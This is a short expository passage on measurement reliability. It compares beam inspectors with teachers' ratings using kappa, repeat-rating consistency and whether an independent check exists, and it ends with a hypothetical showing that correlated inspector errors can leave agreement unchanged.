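| Typical rater's result on the check | 34 of 40 right | – |
| Majority's result on the check | 39 of 40 right | – |
| Grade for checkability | high | low |

The two fields have the same kappa, and the teachers agree with their own earlier ratings much more than the inspectors do. But beam inspection gets the higher grade because sawing open any beam can show whether it is rotten. The repeat test suggests that the inspectors' disagreement is mostly noise and that the teachers have different lasting standards, but there is no independent way to tell which teacher is right.

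The grade would be the same if the inspectors were bad at their job. Suppose sawing the beams open had shown that a typical inspector was right on only 24 of the 40. Agreement could still be 75% if the inspectors' errors were correlated at about 0.48, perhaps because they all mistook surface stains for rot. Kappa would still be 0.50, and the beams would be as checkable as before.
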